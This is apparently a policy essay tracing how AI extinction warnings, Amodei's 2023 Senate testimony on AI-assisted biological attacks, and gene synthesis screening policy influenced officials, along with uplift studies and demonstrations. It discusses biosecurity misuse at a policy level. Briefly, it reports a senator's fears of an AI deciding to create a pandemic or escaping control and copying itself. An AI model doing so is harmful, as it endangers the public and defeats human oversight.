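On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gave no probability. Dario Amodei signed it, more than two years before he put the chance of disaster at 25%. The statement became the best-known general warning about AI risk. A prime minister and the president of the European Commission later quoted it word for word, so its influence is easier to trace than that of most warnings.

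### Why it had only 22 words

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, has told Canadian MPs that he initiated the statement. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organisers first showed it to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so he could speak freely about AI. It then reached several large AI companies, where some employees signed it.

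More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Amodei). Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun of Meta for their work on neural networks. Neither LeCun nor any other Meta leader signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). A few signatories came from well outside the industry, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might do better with AI.

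CAIS kept the statement short to get these signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them worked at the leading companies, and Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that the new statement was for experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the particular risks or the remedies. He thought a list of 30 possible interventions would dilute the message. According to Meyer, he also said people might object to small details in a longer text.

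According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Hendrycks said that many of them had expressed these concerns only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

The sentence secured this agreement by leaving out nearly everything an official might want to ask about. It gives no route to extinction, no probability and no date, and it assigns no task to anybody. Signatories could even disagree about the danger itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, and two days after publication wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and took the sentence to mean that AI deserved a similar effort, which he thought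 "a really low bar". Nobody knows how many others signed with the same understanding.

### London, Washington and Brussels

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, took a mild public position on the statement the day it was published. He shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", as STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports. He told broadcasters the same and said he wanted people to feel reassured.

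Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote a week later that claims about an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. The dates suggest that he had already begun to act. On May 18 he promised "guardrails" for AI, according to LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023). On May 24 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who would all sign the statement. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the topics discussed and mentions a new AI taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. So Sunak heard about the danger from the most important signatories six days before the statement was published, in a meeting where he could ask questions.

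The statement did not immediately change British policy on regulation. A white paper in March had left AI to existing regulators, and the day after the statement appeared, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch".

In Washington the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, would not tell reporters whether President Biden agreed that AI could lead to extinction. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that the administration took reducing its risks seriously, according to *AI will kill us all* (2023). Two months earlier she had laughed at a similar question, an exchange described by Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…*

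The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* presented the laugh as evidence of how far the administration had moved. For the new attitude it cited a federal research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from AI as capable as people. But the White House had released that plan on May 23, a week before the statement. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had also met Altman and Amodei at the beginning of the month. What the statement itself obtained in Washington was a serious answer to a question, which is attention, the lowest level on the scale. (Biden's executive order on AI came five months later and had many other causes.)

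Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full in her annual address to the European Parliament that September, introducing it as a recent warning from hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then asked the Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The Act is binding, but the Commission had proposed it in April 2021, so the statement can at most have helped it pass. Her newer proposals were an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one that reports on climate change, and access to Europe's supercomputers for AI start-ups. The supercomputer access would speed up AI development.

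### Bletchley

Sunak went further than the other two. Within weeks of the statement, he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI in the autumn. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* describes him speaking alongside Hassabis, who had signed the statement and was a government adviser on AI. On October 26, a few days before the summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak quoted the whole sentence in a speech at the Royal Society. He added that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act" (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

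Here Sunak himself cites the warning as a reason to act. The names clearly mattered, because he relies on who was worried and says almost nothing about why. In the same passage he told the public that the risk was nothing to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen.

But by October the sentence wasn't his only evidence. On the same day, his government published its own analysis of AI risks, along with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. It was much more detailed than the sentence and described how AI could cause harm, for example by making it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and by helping criminals commit fraud and cyberattacks.

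Von der Leyen and Sunak both quoted the 2023 sentence on extinction risk. Von der Leyen used it to support passing a law quickly. Six weeks later, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Each leader could use the sentence to support the course they were already on because it names no measure. For the same reason, nobody can trace its influence by comparing it with the measures that followed.

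At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of AI, which counts as a public position. The institute is harder to place on the scale. The government created and funded it, but companies chose to give it access to their models, so it is closest to a voluntary measure. It survived a change of government in 2024 and, renamed the AI Security Institute, was still testing models more than two years after the speech.

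Sunak had also proposed an international panel of experts, which led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio. In 2025 the next government's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited that report when he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A general statement can therefore lead to more specific warnings if it helps persuade a government to pay people to write them. It is impossible to tell from the documents how much the statement contributed and how much the private meetings did.

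### In the briefing room

The campaign group ControlAI built its briefings around the 2023 sentence. More than 100 British parliamentarians have signed the group's own short text. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI adviser García Martínez, covers the first meetings, from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. About a third were with MPs, a similar share with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most of these politicians knew AI only from occasional use of a chatbot.

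According to García Martínez, an adviser who simply tells a parliamentarian that AI could cause extinction will be asked "How so?" and has no authority to draw on in her answer. If she instead quotes the 2023 sentence and hands over the list of signatories, the parliamentarian reads through the names, and the adviser can then explain what worries these people. One parliamentarian who saw the list remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." García Martínez also warns against a pitch dense with technical detail, because parliamentarians must later defend their position in their own words and will avoid a subject if they can't remember the argument.

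One in three of the parliamentarians she met went on to support the campaign publicly, which would be roughly 25 people. In their 2026 review, lgonza and a co-author put the rate at about 48.5%, over more than 160 meetings. The later figure excludes politicians who already supported the cause before their meeting and those who signed by email. The rate may have risen because colleagues had already signed, because ControlAI had improved its pitch, or because it was meeting friendlier people.

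Neither figure comes from a study with a control group. Parliamentarians who agree to spend 45 minutes on the dangers of AI are probably easier to persuade than those who ignore the email, and some might have signed without hearing the sentence. In Lee's experiment, a similar sentence about expert opinion changed officials' views only slightly, so the quotation alone is unlikely to persuade a third of the people who hear it. ControlAI could easily test this by showing the list of names in a randomly chosen half of its meetings and, in the other half, showing it only after the parliamentarians had decided whether to sign.

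A member can sign ControlAI's text without sharing the experts' warning about extinction, because the text only reports that warning. By signing, however, the member endorses the claim that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and the request for binding regulation. The text names no bill and sets no date, so a signatory can later vote against a particular AI law without breaking a promise.

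lgonza's review compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them, with very few staff. The most instructive comparison is with the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to obtain a binding national climate law. In that campaign 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, which is a light commitment, but the demand was for a specific law. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became the Climate Change Act in 2008. Friends of the Earth had other advantages, including more than 100 allied organisations, about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs, and a public that largely accepted the problem. ControlAI's nearest equivalent is the amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which asks for something much more definite than the text that its supporters signed.

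There is less evidence to count in the United States. The policy researcher Akash Wasil has described 50 to 70 meetings on AI risk that he held with congressional staff in 2023, around the time the statement appeared. Aides can tell a member they are interested but cannot sign for the member, so these meetings don't produce a rate to compare with ControlAI's. His account is evidence about how receptive staff were, and it rests on one person's recollection.

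Witnesses use the sentence much as ControlAI's advisers do. Krueger mentioned it early in his testimony to the Canadian MPs, along with the names of Hinton and Bengio, and then added details that it lacks. He told them that superintelligent AI might be about five years away, that nobody knows how to control it, and that governments could stop it by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

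### The case against the sentence

Meyer, writing in Fortune on the day of publication, thought the lack of detail had attracted executives such as Altman because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Hendrycks replied to the general complaint that he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies". It did, but as Sunak and von der Leyen showed, it didn't direct that thought toward any particular policy. The sentence was a weak way to get a binding measure, and CAIS had accepted that weakness to get the signatures.

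Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) make a more suspicious version of the complaint in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argue that the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to reduce the risk, and that the rules these leaders proposed would entrench their power. Altman had supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, and licences can keep out smaller competitors.

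ControlAI hears a similar objection from parliamentarians who suspect that the executives are exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez calls it a fair concern. She answers that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton give the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it gives little support to any proposed remedy, since an honest warning can still come with a self-serving proposal. Her answer also suggests that officials should give the most weight to people who gave something up to speak. Hinton gave up a job, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in 2026, while a chief executive gave up almost nothing by signing the sentence.

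Among academics, the most widely supported complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what companies are doing in the name of AI, not about "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Lazar and colleagues add that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and they doubt that extinction from AI is as pressing as war or climate change.

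CAIS answered that a government can work on both present harms and extinction risk, and that some remedies address both. Its newsletter endorsed a proposal by the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned mainly with present harms, to make developers legally liable for the damage their systems do, which could include copyright infringement as well as chemical weapons. A few weeks earlier, an official on the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023) had argued that measures against present harms would provide a basis for dealing with more powerful systems later.

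Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to see news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people remained more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

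The objection therefore seems wrong about public opinion. It could still be right about legislatures, because a committee that holds a hearing on extinction has one less day for a hearing on facial recognition. Nobody has measured whether extinction displaced other AI topics in legislatures after May 2023. Sunak's speech is a small piece of evidence that it didn't, since he used the sentence in a list that also included fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse.

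### A version that names a measure

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments should not lift until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatories at the time. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, members of royal families and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former White House chief strategist.

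| Statement | What it asked for | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause on the largest models | None signed |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | That governments and others treat the risk as a priority | All three signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until two conditions are met | None signed |

Three texts are too few to prove a rule, but they fit Hendrycks' view that a statement loses signatures when it names a measure. Here, the people who did not sign were those the measure would have restricted. They did not object to every kind of detail, since a week before the May 2023 statement Altman and two colleagues had published their own proposals, including an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy.

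A statement without the executives' signatures is less useful for briefing politicians, because their names surprised parliamentarians most in García Martínez's meetings. An advocate can address this by using both texts, the first to show that the people building AI are worried and the second to show what many other people want done about it. ControlAI has already moved in this direction in Canada, where it met 100 lawmakers in about nine months and now campaigns for a prohibition.

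The 2025 statement gives legislators a more specific remedy than the 2023 one, a ban on superintelligence, but adds little detail about the danger. It leaves open how a superintelligent system would cause harm, when one might exist and who would enforce the ban. To turn the statement into a bill, a legislator would first have to define superintelligence in terms that an inspector could check before anyone had built it.

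## A mechanism with a date: Senate testimony on AI and biological attacks in 2023

Eight weeks after he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Dario Amodei gave the US Senate a much more specific warning, which included a mechanism and a date. On July 25, 2023, he appeared before a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee with Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He said that AI might enable people without specialist training to carry out large-scale biological attacks, perhaps within two to three years. The three years ended in July 2026, so we can compare the forecast with events and follow what governments did in the meantime.

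### What Amodei disclosed

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, mentioned the extinction statement and called the long-term risks "at least potentially real". But he thought they were too abstract and distant to address easily through policy, so he focused on dangers two to three years away.

He explained that some steps in using biology to cause harm require expertise not found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply it. The models of mid-2023 could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued and developers added no safeguards, he saw "a substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years.

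He left out which steps he meant, how many experts took part and how they scored the answers. He called his account "very coarse" and offered any senator a more detailed private briefing. He said that all the officials who had already had one found the results "disquieting". The omissions kept operational detail out of the public record, but senators had to trust a company's account of tests on its own product.

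Amodei based the date on the growth of computing. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a leading model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly a 6- to 20-fold increase a year, or 32- to 8,000-fold over two to three years. Because that range is so wide and he did not explain how much computing a given skill in biology would require, the forecast was an informed guess by someone who had seen unpublished tests.

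Amodei then recommended securing the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to finished models; requiring safety tests and audits of new models before release; and funding research on how to do such tests, preferably through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He did not mention checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which became the main policy response to the danger he described.

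### What the senators took up

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, had read the testimony in advance and used its date in his opening remarks. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he leaves out the third year of the testimony's estimate, saying that the worst biological dangers are two years away and that the time "may be shorter".

Later he told the witnesses that their warning had "really graphic content". But he described an AI that decides by itself to create a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water, while Amodei had described people misusing AI and had put the dangers of autonomous systems further in the future. A law written for one of these dangers might do little about the other.

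Blumenthal made better use of a detail about testing. He recalled Amodei telling him privately about Anthropic's work with leading biosecurity experts, and thought Amodei had also mentioned a company that used graduate students for the same task. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he wanted rules that could change as people learned which tests worked. "The advantages are in the details, not just the devil," Blumenthal said a little later. Details of this kind can help someone draft a bill without helping an attacker.

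Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, followed up on the recommendation about supply chains. He asked where companies made their chips, whether the United States should ban Chinese components, and what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan. Amodei replied that some "very scary applications" were two to three years away, while moving chip production to the United States would take more like five to seven.

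Other questions had little to do with biology. Hawley pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and raised the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened material for OpenAI. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political advertisements and scam calls that imitate a grandchild's voice, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' incomes. Blumenthal began his questions with the 2024 election because he thought no other subject would focus Congress's attention better.

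Reporters had a narrower focus. Bartz's Reuters story, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, quoted Amodei on the missing knowledge and made clear that he did not think AI could yet help build a biological weapon. The mechanism was simple enough to explain in a short news story, though Blumenthal's retelling had lost it.

### Where the executive order's biological provisions came from

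President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, fourteen weeks after the hearing. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help somebody make biological weapons. The order set the computing threshold for reporting a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might be misused for biological weapons and the Pentagon to commission a study.

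The order also required the White House science office to write a framework for synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA suppliers check who their customers are and what they are buying. Agencies that fund life sciences research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

The reporting duty resembles Amodei's second recommendation. But four days before the hearing, seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their models for such dangers, so the White House already knew of the idea.

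The screening provision has a closer match in testimony that Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, gave to a different Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) listed six actions, including identity checks on gene synthesis customers and screening of the sequences they order. Alstott also suggested security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold the order used for its reporting duty. These similarities suggest that the order's drafters drew on RAND or on the same circle of experts. But Alstott had previously worked in the White House science office and on the National Security Council, and he may equally have been recommending what former colleagues had already planned.

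Alstott also made a stronger claim about the danger than Amodei did. He told senators, without citing a study, that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics.

Biosecurity specialists had been working on screening long before either man testified. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists first built a virus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the health department issued guidance for suppliers in 2010, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a Securing Gene Synthesis Act in July 2023, before Amodei spoke.

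Private briefings probably also mattered more than the public testimony. By Amodei's account, officials had heard Anthropic's findings before the hearing, and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, who had tested Anthropic's model, gave a briefing at the White House that year. The people who wrote the order may therefore have known much more than the senators. The testimony deserves little credit for the screening provision, but perhaps some for the attention AI received as a biological risk, because it gave legislators and reporters a version of the argument they could repeat.

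### A framework in doubt after nine days

The White House published its screening framework in April 2024, and the first parts took effect on April 26, 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. In January 2025, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which had created the framework. The revocation ended the duty to report safety tests but left the framework in place. On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that it was unclear whether the old rules still applied.

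The 90 days ran out in August 2025 without a new policy. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stricter screening requirements. But the administration had lost most of the people who could write them. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026, *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, reports that Biden's White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, and that at times after Trump's return nobody there worked solely on it. The staff who covered the subject included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. A White House official replied that the administration was strengthening an inadequate policy. With so few staff, more detail about the danger would have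 done little to speed up the work.

Congress returned to the subject on December 17, 2025, at a House subcommittee hearing on AI and biology. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025), a Johns Hopkins physician, made five recommendations and, for most of them, named the office that should act. For example, she wanted Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, authority to define which biological AI models are dangerous. She also asked Congress to pass a law on gene synthesis. She told members that AI companies could share their safety tests with the government, but that no federal law required them to.

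White House interest revived in 2026, after new models proved capable of breaking into computer networks. On June 2 Trump signed an order that lets developers submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The review is voluntary and covers cybersecurity but not biology, as the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* explains (mattsbiodefense, 2026).

The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined a letter that asked Congress to make synthesis screening mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials among the other signatories. The letter warned that the "knowledge barriers" to obtaining biological weapons might "meaningfully erode". Amodei had described the same mechanism in 2023, but this time he and the others named a measure to address it. Unlike a ban on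 superintelligence, mandatory screening would put duties on an industry other than their own. OpenAI announced a biodefence programme on the day of the letter. The newsletter mattsbiodefense describes AI companies as offering an antidote to their own poison, but still calls mandatory screening obviously right.

In July the administration published a policy on the riskiest life sciences research. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) requires researchers and institutions to certify compliance and keeps federally funded work out of countries of concern. It also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by August the White House was rebuilding its expertise, and that OpenAI had recently held a series of briefings on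 biological risks with White House staff and half a dozen agencies.

The replacement screening policy appeared on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and test whether the screening works. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

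| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers of the largest models, and federal agencies | Revoked |
| Screening framework (2024) | Buyers using federal life sciences money | Replaced |
| Order on advanced AI (June 2026) | Developers who volunteer | In force, without biology |
| Policy on high-risk research (July 2026) | Federally funded researchers and their institutions | In force |
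| Screening policy (November 2026) | Recipients of federal life sciences money, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Being phased in, with full force in October 2027 |
| Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers outside federally funded science as well | Not passed |

The November policy binds the people it covers, but a later president can revise it, as happened to the framework before it. Only Congress can extend screening to private buyers by law, and it has had many proposals. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix of about fifteen pages on legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. Markey and Eshoo's bill lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. The two current bills have supporters in both parties, but they too will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them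 and pass the result early in the next Congress.

### Does AI actually help?

Amodei's evidence was private, but other researchers could test in public whether a person with an AI model gets further than a person with only the internet. The extra help from the model is called uplift.

In September 2023 Alstott, of RAND, told the Senate that existing AI models could already assist biological attacks. RAND published the first large public test of that claim in January 2024. In this red-team study, teams acting as attackers planned imaginary biological attacks, some with an AI model and some without, and experts rated how workable the plans were. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The study did not strictly contradict Alstott, since a model can assist an attacker without doing better than a search engine, but it made his claim look too strong.

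Tests in 2025 pointed the other way. In February, according to CSIS, OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In an Anthropic trial of attack planning, one employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91%, but the average score was below 80%, the level at which Anthropic would consider the risk of catastrophic misuse substantially higher. In April, outside researchers found that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

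Two studies published in February 2026 explain much of the disagreement. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biological problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices probably could have gotten more out of them. The study had 57 participants, and solving a problem on a computer does not show that someone could make an experiment work.

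*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to work through five tasks related to producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' usual misuse filters, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

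So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Pooling the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. But their belief that the models were helping fell over the eight weeks, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

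According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the two studies suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, trials on novices could understate the danger from someone slightly better prepared.

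There is little newer evidence. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported a small trial that compared how much its own model and a rival's, Kimi K3, helped novices to plan. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the result as not statistically significant. Because both groups had an AI model, the trial also could not have measured how much AI helps beyond the internet alone. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage. Evidence is scarce partly because large studies are expensive. According to mattsbiodefense, a large enough laboratory study costs millions of dollars, while a set of test questions costs tens to hundreds of thousands. Mattsbiodefense adds that by June 2026 the trial by Hong and colleagues was the only one big enough to settle much.

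### How the forecast turned out

Amodei was roughly right about the models' knowledge. Within two years of the hearing, models were outperforming most specialists on written tests of practical virology. In 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution.

But Amodei had forecast a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, and one of those pieces is hands-on laboratory skill. The laboratory trial took place almost exactly two years after his testimony, and the models available that summer did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the work. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026, so it is unknown whether the rest of his forecast came true within three years. Nobody is known to have used AI to carry out a large-scale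 biological attack, but that does not refute his forecast, because it was about models without safeguards and the leading companies have added them.

He had also given no probability, so the forecast can't be scored. At the hearing he said that, "to focus people's minds", he would target 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024. This suggests he chose the years partly for their effect on Congress. According to CSIS, Anthropic issued a similar timeline in 2025. A sceptic could fairly have asked by then whether the danger would always be two to three years away.

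The date did little to hurry the government. The new screening policy will reach full force fifteen months after the three years ended.

### Why screening travelled furthest

Synthesis screening has come closer to a lasting rule than anything else officials proposed after 2023 to reduce biological risks from AI. Testing of AI models, Amodei's own priority, is still voluntary under federal policy. Both were proposed in response to the same warning, so the difference in outcome must come from the measures themselves.

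Suppliers had been screening for years, software for it existed, and two administrations that disagreed about most AI policy both wanted it. But in 2023 there was no agreed way to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, as Amodei told the Senate.

It also has support from the companies it would regulate. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which draws on interviews with gene synthesis companies and scientists who favour legislation, argues that uniform standards would help innovation. Firms that pay for screening are now at a disadvantage against firms that skip it, and a general rule would remove that disadvantage. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the measure's political momentum to industry support, bipartisan security concerns and several biosecurity incidents. AI companies were much more divided about rules for themselves.

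Officials could also support screening without settling the dispute about uplift. A check on orders makes an attack harder whether the buyer learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course, so a general estimate of the danger is enough to justify it.

Finally, people can explain the measure without revealing anything dangerous. A supplier should find out who is buying and whether the order is hazardous. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the June letter, called that "a reasonable thing for society to insist upon". A legislator can defend it in public without knowing which sequences are hazardous or why. The November policy leaves that list to NIST.

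The measure is simple, but experts see gaps in it. The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but finds some key terms vague and regrets that it covers only federally funded scientists, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in Science. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins warns that there are other ways to obtain dangerous pathogens, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do its job. CSIS adds that suppliers who compare orders with lists of known threats will miss new ones designed by AI. When CSIS wrote, American regulations listed only 63 agents and toxins, or about 150 counting those under export control.

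Describing those gaps in too much detail could help an attacker. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies and public disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. A campaigner can tell Congress that many suppliers don't screen, but should name those suppliers only to officials who can act on the information.

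## Demonstrations to officials

At a demonstration, officials can see for themselves what an AI system does, and they can often ask questions or type their own instructions. By contrast, the senators who questioned Dario Amodei in July 2023 had to take his word for what Anthropic's tests had found. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, called the experience of a demonstration "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson" at a September 2026 event on Capitol Hill described by NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

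Demonstrations hold officials' attention, but there is no good evidence that any of the best-known ones led to a law or rule. Several also proved less than they seemed to.

### A senator's cloned voice

On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches in the Senate, and ChatGPT had written the words. The text was a bland warning about technology outpacing regulation, and people in the room chuckled, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator’s Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023). Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. According to Hendrix's transcript, he added that advances in AI are "no longer fantasies of science fiction".

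The recording was strong evidence about voice cloning because everyone in the room knew Blumenthal's voice and could judge the copy by listening to it. In July, at the hearing where Amodei testified, Blumenthal recalled that the voice had "mesmerized and deeply frightened a lot of people", although people in the room had chuckled. People watching at home may have been more frightened, or he may have exaggerated the reaction.

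Blumenthal also drew more from the recording than it could support. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a release from his office, he moves straight from the cloned voice to people's fear of an AI system that escapes control and copies itself, but a convincing imitation of a senator isn't evidence about whether a system could do that.

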